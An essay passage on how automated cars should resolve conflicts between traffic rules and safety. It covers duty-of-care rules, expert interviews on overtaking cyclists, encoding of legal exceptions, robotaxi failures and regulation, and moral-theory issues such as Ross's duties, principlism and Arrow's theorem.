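Now suppose the cyclist has veered into the automated car's path and another car is coming the other way. D'Amato and colleagues would have the automated car brake as hard as it can and stay on its own side, even if it hits her. The people in the oncoming car have done nothing to create the danger, and the automated car may not breach its duty of care to them to avoid hitting the cyclist.

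A car that minimised harm would compare the expected number of serious injuries from each option. Suppose braking in lane gives a 30% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist, and swerving gives a 5% chance of seriously injuring each of two people in the oncoming car. Leaving aside the car's own passengers, the expected number is 0.3 for braking and 0.1 for swerving, so the car would swerve.

Gerdes objects that drivers who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and that under harm minimisation their safety would depend on other people's mistakes. Someone who strayed into the road could cause a car to steer towards someone who had not. This is the strongest argument against harm minimisation, and it would hold even if the car's predictions were perfect. Gerdes also repeats the team's practical objection that no car can predict the outcomes reliably. That argument is weaker because the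 Ford and Stanford planner also has to predict collisions, and its second duty depends on a prediction that keeping the rule would do more harm.

The best objection to the duty-of-care rule is that it doesn't account for how serious each harm is. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, and also forbid the car to come closer than the minimum distance to anyone uninvolved. Taken literally, the rule requires the car to hit the cyclist at 38 km/h if the only alternative is to scrape the oncoming car's mirror, or to pass it uncomfortably close without touching it, though few people in the oncoming car would want the cyclist hit to spare them that.

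The rule also applies no matter who is to blame. Gerdes describes it as settling the conflict with the person who caused it, which suits a cyclist who runs a red light. But the planner treats a cyclist the same way if they hit a pothole or if the automated car endangered them by its own error. The cyclist is not to blame in those cases, so the reason for letting them bear the risk no longer applies, though the reason for protecting the oncoming driver does.

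D'Amato and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1985 that one may not violate a person's rights to produce a better overall outcome. Her paper only partly supports them, because she also held that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. A Dutch court case is also evidence against the strict rule. *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, by Prakken, describes a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and crashed into another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. However, excusing a startled person is different from approving a policy for a fleet.

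A compromise would forbid the car from putting an uninvolved person at serious risk but let it impose a small risk, such as that of a scraped mirror or having to brake suddenly. The Ford and Stanford team wanted to avoid making the car estimate severity, but under this rule it would only have to do so well enough to tell a scrape from a head-on crash.

### Eighteen experts and a slow cyclist

The most detailed evidence of expert opinion on the cyclist who is merely slow comes from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, psychology and law.

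They first asked what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Six concern law and society (legal compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, local norms, public acceptance and the environment). Two concern the trip itself (efficiency and comfort). The other five are safety, interaction with other people, continuous control of the vehicle, the driver's alertness, and the handover of control.

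The experts then watched a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The road has a solid double yellow line and no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should overtake. They argued that a long queue would frustrate other drivers and increase risk, that stop-and-go traffic causes emissions, and that a cyclist may find a car close behind stressful. The experts were more divided about what the car would actually do. Several expected it to follow because its makers had programmed it to obey the law, and five expected the person inside to take over and overtake.

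Safety was the most important reason on both sides. Some experts thought overtaking was the dangerous choice, while others worried about what impatient drivers behind the car might do. The experts also disagreed about whether overtaking broke any rule. One said that British law lets drivers pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h), but at 25 km/h the cyclist would be too fast for that exception.

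Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When following a rule strictly would get in the way of values such as comfort or efficiency, the car should act pragmatically, as long as it fully maintains safety. The car should still follow the rules by default, and any deviations should be carefully limited.

The interviews give these guidelines only modest support. The interviewers asked what would happen next, and the experts who said what *should* happen mostly did so unprompted, so it is not known what all 18 thought should happen. Suryana and colleagues also describe one expert as an advocate of strict rule-following but list the same person among those who would overtake.

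The safety condition also excludes more cases than it seems to. At 50 km/h, a car that has to gain 30 metres on a cyclist doing 25 km/h needs 4.3 seconds and covers 60 metres. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60 metres meanwhile, so the overtaking car needs at least 120 metres of clear road, even without a safety margin. Engineers often paint double lines where drivers can't see that far. An empty lane is hardly any evidence of safety on a blind bend, though it is good evidence on a long straight.

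A driver-assistance system can avoid the question by keeping to its lane and letting the driver decide, but a robotaxi has no driver.

### Lower overall risk as the test

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) take up the European expert group's recommendation to study when automated vehicles may break traffic rules. Three of the five authors had served in the group. Under the paper's proposal, a car may break a rule whenever doing so poses a lower overall risk of harm than keeping it, even if no collision is imminent. If a queue behind the cyclist did make dangerous overtaking likely, this test might allow the car to cross the line, although the Ford and Stanford rules would not.

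In 178 responses to a British government-backed consultation by the Law Commission, a majority of respondents would let an automated car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would let it do so at low speed to make way for an emergency vehicle, which the Highway Code tells human drivers not to do. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Nobody wanted automated cars to go much faster than the speed limit. Some would allow speeding for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives, while others feared that any tolerance would become the new limit.

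Support for breaking a rule therefore fell as the reason shifted from safety to convenience. The Delft experts seem more permissive, but the two groups answered different questions, and a car on the pavement frightens people more than one in an empty lane.

Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the exceptions in advance. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each possible action on safety and other values. The car would choose the action with the highest score. Elected legislators would set the formula after public consultation, and every manufacturer would use it. It would apply all the time, because nobody can define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to require it.

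This would stop manufacturers from setting the trade-offs privately. But nobody had written such a function when Reed and colleagues proposed it, and the disagreements in the consultation would become disagreements about its weights. A function based only on total risk could also direct a car at the oncoming driver in the earlier example. Legislators could prevent that by adding a limit on the risk to any uninvolved person, and the function would then begin to resemble a hierarchy of duties.

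### Writing exceptions into software

A programmer can write an exception formally in two ways, both of which Prakken explains with the Dutch rule that drivers keep to the right. For the double line, one way is to write separate rules and rank them:

- Rule A: if there is a solid line, do not cross it.
- Rule B: if a stalled vehicle blocks the lane and the opposite lane is clear, crossing is permitted.
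- Rule C: if a police officer gives a direction, follow it.
- C outranks B, and B outranks A.

The other way is to put the exceptions into the rule itself:

- Rule A: if there is a solid line and no exception applies, do not cross it.
- An exception applies if, and only if, a stalled vehicle blocks the lane and the opposite lane is clear, or an officer directs traffic across the line.

(A full version of the second form also has to cancel the stalled-vehicle exception when an officer forbids crossing.)

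The ranked version is closer to how legislators write and easier to update. The version with built-in exceptions is easier to check, because an engineer can link a particular behaviour of the car to a single rule. Prakken suggests writing the ranked version first and having software convert it into the version with exceptions.

Manas and colleagues describe a similar framework in which a base rule has layers of exceptions above it. A monitor that uses it can report whether the car crossed a solid line and whether an exception justified the crossing, and record which one.

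The words "and only if" close the list of exceptions, so the car may not cross for the fallen cyclist, whom nobody thought to include. A programmer can add a general clause that permits crossing whenever staying in lane would cause danger. Dutch law has a similar provision, which forbids causing danger or obstructing traffic and takes priority over the detailed rules. But the car then has to judge what counts as danger, which the detailed rules were meant to avoid. Prakken concludes that the logic handles known exceptions well but doesn't help a car recognise new ones.

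Applying even a known exception requires judgement. A row of stationary cars may be parked or queuing at a traffic light, and a car behind them should go round only if they are parked.

### Who has to justify the exception

Rules of this kind allow an exception only when the software can establish that it applies. If the software can't establish that the opposite lane is clear, it assumes that no exception applies and does not cross the line. This is a good default when crossing could kill someone.

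The law often places the burden in the same way. A defendant who pleads necessity has to show that its conditions hold. In Britain, a driver who takes a car onto a footpath commits an offence unless the driver proves that it was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Dutch civil law goes further by making the owner of a car that injures a pedestrian or cyclist liable, even if the driver broke no rule, unless the owner proves that circumstances beyond anyone's control caused the accident. Courts seldom accept this defence, and almost never when the victim is under 14.

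Unjustified exceptions will be easier to find with automated cars. Police miss most small breaches by human drivers because nobody sees them. An automated car continuously records its speed and position. Reed and colleagues point out that someone could therefore identify every breach, and prosecutors would have to decide which to pursue.

A company that wants to rely on an exception should therefore keep a record of what the car detected, which lawful manoeuvres it considered and why it rejected them. The record should include the raw sensor data, so that investigators can check what was really on the road.

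### Robotaxis on the road

Few of the robotaxi failures that worried American regulators in 2026 involved a car breaking a rule for a good reason. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman's July report for Bloomberg, describes three kinds of failure. The cars' logs are not public, so any diagnosis has to rely on how the cars behaved.

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, so the rule was not missing, though state laws differ on details such as whether oncoming traffic must stop on a divided road. Most likely the software misapplied the rule, either by failing to recognise that the bus had stopped for children or by deciding too early that it was safe to go on. The software may instead have recognised the bus but ranked keeping traffic moving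 above stopping, though nothing in the public accounts suggests this.

Waymo's cars also drove through construction zones at speed. The company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its service on freeways. Again, the rules existed, but the cars may have misapplied them by failing to recognise the cones and signs. Alternatively, they may have detected the cones and signs but followed a stored map of the usual lanes, which would mean the rules were ranked wrongly. Dutch law makes the correct ranking explicit by giving temporary signs priority over permanent ones.

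Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July the US Department of Transportation told developers to keep their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. The department said a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

This failure comes closest to a missing rule. Traffic codes require drivers to make way and to obey police officers, but they are written as if someone is at the wheel to hear the instruction. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis away. The rules may also be ranked wrongly. Stopping whenever the car is unsure is a sensible rule on most streets, but in front of a fire station, clearing the way has to take priority.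 The Ford and Stanford planner could have the same problem, because it accepts stopping in a "safe state" as a good end to an emergency manoeuvre, and a position that is safe for the car may block an ambulance.

These failures can occur in cars that crash less often than human drivers. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Crash figures don't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

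### Testing behaviour

NHTSA plans to test how automated cars behave in traffic. It will first ask the public and the industry for comments, then define "behavioural competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to the official regulatory agenda, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable, and NHTSA will also look for metrics to predict and track safety.

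NHTSA, the US regulator, relies on recalls and enforcement after something has gone wrong. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, and proposed to let vehicles without manual controls omit the brake pedal.

Fixed tests work well for the three kinds of failure, because a test track can have a school bus with flashing lights, cones closing a lane and an officer waving traffic through a red light. But manufacturers can tune their software to a fixed test, so NHTSA would need to vary details such as the position of the cones or the officer's gestures.

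Tsipursky proposes that manufacturers list the situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or people's safety, and demonstrate what the car does in each. They would also define what a remote operator may authorise and log what the operator does authorise. This would reveal hidden exceptions. But manufacturers can't list situations they haven't thought of, so the regulator should add to the list from incident reports.

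A test with a cyclist and a double yellow line would be hard to grade. If the cyclist falls and the opposite lane is empty, a car that crosses the line to avoid her should pass the test. If she is only slow, the examiner needs to know whether the car may legally cross the line to overtake her. State traffic codes decide that, and NHTSA does not write them. A car could therefore pass a federal test with a manoeuvre that would bring a fine in some states.

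## Whether rules can be combined without a single moral theory

An engineer who ranks safety above lane keeping has combined two rules without naming a moral theory. Some philosophers think nothing more is necessary, while others think the ranking is arbitrary unless a theory supports it. Part of the dispute is about what "a single theory" means. It can mean any of three things:

- one basic value, from which everything else that matters gets its importance
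- one complete ranking, which puts any set of possible actions in order from best to worst, with ties allowed but no gaps or cycles
- one justification, meaning a general account of why the ranking is correct.

Utilitarianism offers all three, but each can exist without the others. Two engineers who care only about injuries share a basic value but may still rank paths differently. For example, one path might expose a cyclist to a 3% risk of injury and a pedestrian to none, while another exposes each of them to a 2% risk. An engineer who adds up the risks prefers the first path, and one who protects the worst-off person prefers the second. Conversely, a strict order of five duties ranks every action without relying on a single basic value.

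A car always ends up doing something, so it needs a complete ranking of at least the paths open to it. That ranking may not have to come from a single value or justification.

Even the usual definitions of an ethical theory do not require a single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* lists Martha Nussbaum's criteria. On her account, an ethical theory must be explicit, fairly general and universalizable. It must also give practical recommendations, systematically extend our beliefs and show how to test whether those beliefs are correct. GenEth's driving principle meets most of these criteria. It fails the last one because the program tests clauses against the ethicist's verdicts but tests the verdicts only for consistency.

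### Ross's case for many duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. If only good results mattered, breaking the promise would be a duty. Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection, and that only a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

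Similarly, a car that stops and flashes its lights to let a pedestrian cross has made something like a promise. If it then drove on because the drivers queuing behind would together save slightly more time than she would lose, she could fairly complain, even if she was in no danger.

Utilitarians reply that broken promises damage trust, and that counting this damage favours keeping the promise. Ross answers that we can always imagine a larger gain from breaking the promise, one that slightly outweighs even the damage to trust, and that such a small surplus still doesn't seem to justify breaking it. He adds the case of two men dying alone together, where breaking a promise could not affect anyone's trust in promises afterwards.

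All of this relies on convictions about cases, and Ross defended relying on them. He called the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people "the data of ethics". He would discard a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, just as a scientist discards an observation only when it conflicts with more accurate ones. He would also reject a theory that contradicts what people still believe after careful thought.

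The comparison with science makes moral convictions seem easier to check than they are. Physicists can check a thermometer against another kind of instrument, but convictions can only be checked against other convictions, and a whole society may share the same prejudice. Ross's critics face the same difficulty, because they also treat convictions as evidence when they reject a theory for approving of obviously terrible acts.

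Ross is less helpful to an engineer on ranking, because he offers no procedure that a car could follow. He held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, which implies that the available acts can be ranked. But he thought no general rule could produce this ranking, and he compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is overall. When critics complained that this gave no guidance, he replied, fairly, that a utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure must also rely on opinion to decide which is the greater good.

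The essay *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* defends Ross against the charge that his list of duties has no system. It compares the list to Euclid's geometry, which is considered systematic even though none of its five axioms is derived from the others. But Euclid's axioms never conflict, so the comparison does not address a rule-writer's main difficulty, which is conflict between duties.

### Agreeing on cases but not on reasons

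People with different theories often reach the same verdict. Sunstein (1995) describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* how participants in legal disputes settle on a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. His lectures on the idea, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with a remark by John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

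Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists can all approve of programming a car to brake for a pedestrian whom the driver has not noticed, though for different reasons. A utilitarian wants to prevent the injury, a Kantian thinks the pedestrian is owed respect as a person, and a contractualist thinks the pedestrian could reasonably reject any rule that let the car hit her.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. The UN rules' standard of a "competent and careful" driver is an agreement on a phrase. Governments could accept it partly because it specified no numbers, but someone has to supply them before a car can follow the standard.

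Agreement on particular cases has a different weakness, because people who agree for different reasons can disagree about a new case. Suppose a dog runs into the road, and braking hard would probably injure the people in the car behind. A utilitarian has to count the dog's suffering, but a Kantian who thinks that only persons have claims of their own does not, so their agreement about the pedestrian won't settle what to do about the dog. A court can wait until such a case arrives and then decide it narrowly, but a car needs at least a default before anyone drives it.

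Doctors and medical ethicists have worked with partial agreement for decades. The best-known framework, published by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress in 1979, has four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (providing benefits) and justice. These are mid-level principles, more general than a rule about consent forms but less general than a moral theory. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, traces them to common morality (the norms that all reasonable people share) and to the traditions of medicine. He says that people agree much more on these norms than on any philosophical theory.

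When two principles conflict, ethicists can balance them, or specify them by adding detail until the conflict goes away. Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research and owes care to present patients and knowledge to future ones. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. Another allows it if the doctor tells the patients about both roles, which adds a new duty.

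A rule-writer could treat the speeding driver in the same way. "Respect the driver's choice" conflicts with "protect others", and a specified rule might let the driver override the speed limiter for half a minute at a time. Beauchamp, like the Andersons, uses reflective equilibrium between principles and considered judgements to decide whether a specification is acceptable. He rejects both a single ultimate principle and a fixed priority order among rules, so a car with a strict ranking of rules would not be following his method. He also thinks that everyone has to use judgement when principles conflict. Engineers have to use it in advance, without seeing the particular case.

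Casuistry decides a new case by comparing it with settled ones, much as a judge uses precedents. Principles come second, if they are used at all. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) after working with an American national commission on medical research in the 1970s. Toulmin recalled that the commissioners mostly agreed about particular cases but began to disagree when they explained their reasons in terms of principles.

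GenEth starts from six settled cases, as casuistry does, but then turns them into clauses. A car that relied only on casuistry would instead follow the most similar settled case, which can lead it to the wrong action. When a driver is about to hit an empty parked car, the differentials for taking control are (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm. When a driver moves into a clear lane to get round an object, they are (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). The two lists differ by two points in total, and every other settled case differs by at least four. The car would therefore follow the lane-change case and let the driver hit the parked car.

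A human casuist would see at once that the two points on collision matter more than anything the cases have in common. But to build that judgment into software, someone has to state in general how much each kind of difference matters, and such a statement is close to being a principle. Beauchamp likewise thinks casuistry and principles are compatible and that each fills gaps in the other.

### The checklist objection

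K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 to criticize the practice of using principles in place of a moral theory. They later developed their argument with Charles Culver. Annoni (2026) describes the argument and the replies to it in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

Clouser and Gert object that the four principles are only chapter headings. A principle such as Mill's principle of utility guides action because it summarises a theory, which anyone in doubt can consult. Beauchamp and Childress took autonomy from Kant and beneficence from Mill without adopting their theories. Clouser and Gert argue that the resulting principles list what to think about but don't settle conflicts between those considerations. Specification doesn't solve this, because two people can specify the same principles in opposite ways and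 nothing in the method shows which of them is right.

They also accuse principlism of mixing up moral rules with moral ideals. Everybody can obey a rule, such as "do not kill", all the time and towards everyone, and anyone who breaks it without a good reason is liable to punishment. Morality encourages ideals, such as relieving suffering, but nobody can relieve all suffering, so people have to choose whom to help. The distinction is useful in driving, where not running into a pedestrian is a rule in Gert's sense and using the car to shield her from someone else's car is an ideal. GenEth would score both under "prevention of imminent harm to persons".

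In Gert's alternative, a person facing a hard case first describes it using only morally relevant features that anyone could understand, then asks what would happen if everybody knew that people were allowed to act this way in such cases. The act is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree. Presumably everyone would favour letting a car cross a double line to avoid a fallen cyclist if the other lane is clearly empty. Crossing it to save a minute would probably be controversial, since some people would accept the extra risk and others would not.

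Gert's theory has a single justification but no complete ranking. In controversial cases it gives the engineer about as much guidance as principlism does, which weakens the claim that principles fail because they lack a theory. The theory still helps by requiring impartiality and identifying which cases are controversial.

Beauchamp and Childress accept that they have no general moral theory and that unspecified principles do little more than classify. Annoni explains that, in their view, people never start with bare principles because they already have intuitions, shared norms, laws and professional standards. Beauchamp and Childress also reject a sharp line between rules and ideals. Gert himself accepted a duty to help a child who collapses in one's arms, and doctors have positive duties because of their role. Robotaxi companies could also have duties because of their role, such as making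 way for ambulances.

Annoni thinks these replies explain where the principles get their content, but not why anyone should accept the result. Doctors who specify what "autonomy" requires have a stake in the answer, and a profession may settle on whatever suits it. To prevent this, the method needs a standard of impartiality, which presupposes at least a minimal moral theory. Annoni's example is an international code of medical ethics drafted mainly by doctors, the people it regulates. Carmakers who wrote their own rules about protecting passengers would deserve the same suspicion.

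This is a good argument, though the theory it requires can be minimal. An engineer could test a set of rules by swapping the people in each scenario, putting the car's owner on the bicycle and the cyclist in the car, and checking that the verdict does not change merely because of who they are. Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists could all accept that test, each for their own reasons. The need for impartiality is therefore a reason to give the rules some justification, but it does not show that everyone has to share the same complete moral theory.

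The objection that principles are only a checklist applies to GenEth's five features, but less to its clauses, which settle some conflicts. The objection about impartiality applies to both, because one ethicist chose the features, the scores and the verdicts.

### Testing reasons instead of collecting verdicts

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) criticize the Andersons' method. They argue that ethicists' intuitions are unreliable, that the method gives no answer where ethicists disagree, and that it gives autonomy arbitrary weights.

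The evidence for the first point is thin. Hooker and Kim cite research showing that irrelevant details influence people's moral intuitions, and a review they interpret as showing that professionals do no better. They admit in a footnote that the review examines whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs, so it doesn't directly measure their intuitions. The second point is sound for a driverless car, which has to do something when ethicists disagree.

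To show that the weights are arbitrary, they imagine a company that gives false evidence against an innocent manager, sending her to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Her autonomy should not be worth 5,000 times as much just because more people would profit from violating it.

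This is a strong objection to adding up scores, but GenEth's clauses don't have to add them up. A clause can set a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit can outweigh. But in the driving principle, none of the four clauses that can favour taking control contains such a minimum, so the driver has less protection than the method could provide.

Hooker and Kim's alternative examines a person's reasons for acting. They describe an action as a plan with the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and for a machine the plan belongs to the programmer. The plan has to pass three tests:

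1. **Generalization.** The reasons must still make sense if everyone who has them acts in the same way.
2. **Autonomy.** The plan must not conflict with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent.
3. **Utility.** Among the plans that pass the first two tests, it must produce at least as much expected benefit as any other.

One example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting on time. If every ambulance driver in a hurry did this, the city would stop it, so the plan fails the first test. The driver can't make it pass by adding details such as "when I am meeting my boss", because the plan has to state the real reasons in their most general form.

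*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) applies the tests to an emergency in which a pedestrian runs in front of a fast car while another car follows close behind. Braking hard might cause a crash with the following car, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. The driver can rationally believe that braking is compatible with the plans of the person behind, who may stop in time, but cannot rationally believe that driving into the pedestrian is compatible with all of the pedestrian's plans. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the driver should brake.

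The answer is right, but it relies heavily on the word "certain". Kim and colleagues say that braking passes even if avoiding the crash behind is improbable. Braking would therefore pass even if it had a 95% chance of killing two people in that crash and the pedestrian faced only a broken leg. If the pedestrian had a 1% chance of jumping clear, not braking would pass as well, and the choice would depend on the utility test. If injury were certain either way, both options would fail, and the method would give no more guidance than the ethicists whom Hooker and Kim wanted to replace.

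Their account of autonomy is more successful. They describe someone who plans to cross the street if no cars are coming but doesn't notice an approaching car. Pulling this person back does not violate their autonomy, because they never planned to step in front of a car. A driver who has not seen a pedestrian likewise planned to drive on only if the road was clear, so a car that brakes for the pedestrian does not go against that plan. GenEth scores the same intervention as a loss of autonomy, so it can justify braking only if preventing harm outweighs that loss.

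Kim and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell whether ethicists are usually right without independently knowing the correct principles, and that anyone who knew those principles would not need to rely on ethicists. But people judge ethical tests by their verdicts too. If the autonomy test had permitted driving into the pedestrian, its authors would presumably have taken that verdict as evidence against the test and revised it. Applying the tests also requires human judgement about what someone's real reasons are and what it is rational to believe. The tests are probably most useful as a check on ethicists' verdicts.

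### When a reason disappears

Both Ross and the Andersons assume that a feature that counts in favour of one action counts in favour of every action that has it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. In his view, called particularism, a feature that is a reason for acting in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against acting.

Leaving the lane normally counts against a manoeuvre. But when a driver crosses the line to let an ambulance pass from behind, leaving the lane seems not to count against the manoeuvre at all, rather than being a small wrong that a greater good outweighs.

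GenEth has trouble with cases where a car should move over for an ambulance. The lane clause requires an advantage of only one point on lane keeping, and holding the lane scores two points higher than moving over. If the ethicist adds a feature for giving way, the clause will still support holding the lane unless it gets a new minimum. The ethicist could instead score lane keeping as zero whenever an ambulance needs to pass. But then the scores depend on a judgement of the whole situation, and the principle determines less of the outcome.

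Ross can accept the ambulance case, because lane keeping is at most a derived duty, which can lapse. To refute him, Dancy needs a case in which a basic consideration loses its force, and it's hard to think of one on the road. Even in an emergency, it's hard to see how saving someone from injury could be no reason at all to brake. Particularism therefore gives a serious reason to doubt rules about lanes and signals, but a much weaker reason to doubt rules about harm.

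A strict particularist would also deny that any finite list of exceptions is complete. A neural network trained on many cases might imitate a particularist's sensitivity to the details of each case, but its trade-offs would be hard to inspect.

### Arrow's theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on combining rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved it in 1951 for voters who rank candidates, and it applies equally to rules that rank a car's possible paths. Suppose there are at least three paths and a finite number of rules, and each rule only puts the paths in order. Arrow's conditions for combining the orders are:

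- The method works for any set of orders the rules might produce.
- The result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every rule places one path above another, so does the result.
- The result for two paths depends only on how the rules order those two, regardless of what other paths are available.

Arrow proved that any method meeting all four conditions makes one rule a dictator. Whenever that rule ranks one path above another, the combined ranking does too, even if every other rule ranks them the other way.

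Combining rules by majority vote can cause problems. A car behind a cyclist can stay behind, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and pass wide.

| Rule | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Stay behind | Squeeze past | Pass wide |
| Travel time | Squeeze past | Pass wide | Stay behind |
| Cyclist's comfort | Pass wide | Stay behind | Squeeze past |

Two of the three rules rank staying behind above squeezing past, two rank squeezing past above passing wide, and two rank passing wide above staying behind. The majority ranking is therefore circular.

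Awarding points for each position in a ranking avoids the circle but breaks the last condition. Suppose three rules rank braking above swerving and two rank swerving above braking, so braking wins. The planner then generates a third path, which every rule ranks below swerving. The first three rules rank it last, and the other two rank it above braking. If first place earns two points, second earns one and third earns none, braking gets six points and swerving gets seven. Adding a path that the car would not take has changed its choice from braking to swerving.

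Lexical priority meets all four conditions, and its top rule is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Prakken describes an order of this kind in Dutch traffic law, where a police officer's instructions take priority over signs and rules, traffic lights over signs about giving way, and signs over general rules. Nobody minds the officer being a dictator in this sense. A dictator among voters is unfair to the other voters, but a lane rule has no interests, so outranking it wrongs nobody. The objection to a dictatorial rule is practical, since it so rarely leaves a tie for lower rules to break.

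A rulebook can avoid a dictator by leaving some pairs of paths unranked, which gives up completeness, or by limiting the choice. If the only choice is the car's speed, and each rule ranks one speed highest and others lower the further they are from it, majority voting among an odd number of rules never produces a cycle. For example, if the highest-ranked speeds of three rules are 30, 40 and 50 km/h, the car drives at 40. Cycles become possible once the choice also includes the car's position on the road.

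The usual way around Arrow's problem is to use magnitudes, so that a large loss on one rule can outweigh a small gain on another. But the magnitudes have to be comparable. Suppose one path takes the car half a metre over the line, and another keeps it in lane at 10 km/h above the limit. If each metre over the line adds one penalty point and each km/h over the limit adds a tenth of a point, the first path scores 0.5, the second scores 1, and the car crosses the line. If a programmer changes the unit from metres to feet but keeps one point per unit, the first path scores 1.6 and the car speeds instead, because the same distance now carries a larger penalty. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's problem returns if each rule has its own numbers and there is no common scale.

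Trade-offs therefore need an exchange rate between rules. An exchange rate does not imply that both rules matter for the sake of one thing, net good, though a utilitarian may say it does. Any ranking of a finite list of paths, even a lexical one, can be written as a list of scores if the ranking has no cycles, so a single score does not prove that there is a single value. Someone can judge that a serious injury matters more than a small broken promise without thinking that promises matter only because of the good they do.

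### Traffic law as a social contract

D'Amato and colleagues avoid choosing a moral theory by treating traffic law as a social contract. This is a sensible division of labor, because the law already settles many conflicts and elected legislators can change it. But it leaves open why the contract binds people, and there are at least two accounts of that.

The first is that people have agreed to it, through what Ross saw as an implicit promise made by living under a country's laws. This is fairly convincing for someone who applies for a driving licence, but much less so for a six-year-old on a pavement, who bears some of the risk without having accepted any terms.

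On the second account, people would agree to the rules if they considered them fairly. This covers the child, but it is contractualism, which is a moral theory. A utilitarian could also support traffic law because it prevents crashes. The social contract therefore lets people keep different justifications, as Sunstein's agreements do, but they still need a justification.

It is also unclear which rules the contract includes. Prakken notes that drivers in a queue may all travel slightly above the limit, which is illegal but socially acceptable. He also cites a Google car that California police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety. The state's rule against obstructing traffic makes an exception for speeds that safe driving requires, so someone still had to decide between safety and efficiency.

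### Weighing several theories at once

People who can't decide between moral theories could use several of them. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim propose that designers choose the action with the highest expected moral value. Designers would estimate how likely each theory is to be correct and how good or bad each action is according to it. For each action, they would multiply the two estimates for each theory and add the results.

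In the case of the cyclist who veers into a car's path while another car is coming the other way, braking in lane gives 0.3 expected serious injuries and swerving gives 0.1. Suppose a designer gives a 40% probability to the view that only the number of injuries matters, and 60% to the view that endangering the people in the oncoming car is wrong, while braking is not. If that wrong is as bad as one serious injury, the expected badness of swerving is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64 and that of braking is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the car brakes. If the wrong is only a tenth as bad as an injury, the figure for swerving falls to 0.10 and the car swerves. The decision changes when the wrong is as bad as about 0.13 serious injuries.

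Neither theory supplies that figure, because the wrong does not exist under the first and is not measured in injuries under the second. The problem of comparable magnitudes therefore arises between theories as well as between rules. If the theories only rank the options, Arrow's theorem also applies to them. Acting on the most probable theory alone avoids the comparison by making that theory the dictator in Arrow's sense. If swerving is infinitely wrong under some theory, even a tiny probability that the theory is correct outweighs everything else.

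Expected moral value lets designers avoid committing to one basic value, but it relies on a view about how to act when unsure, which also needs defending. Designers could be uncertain about that view too.

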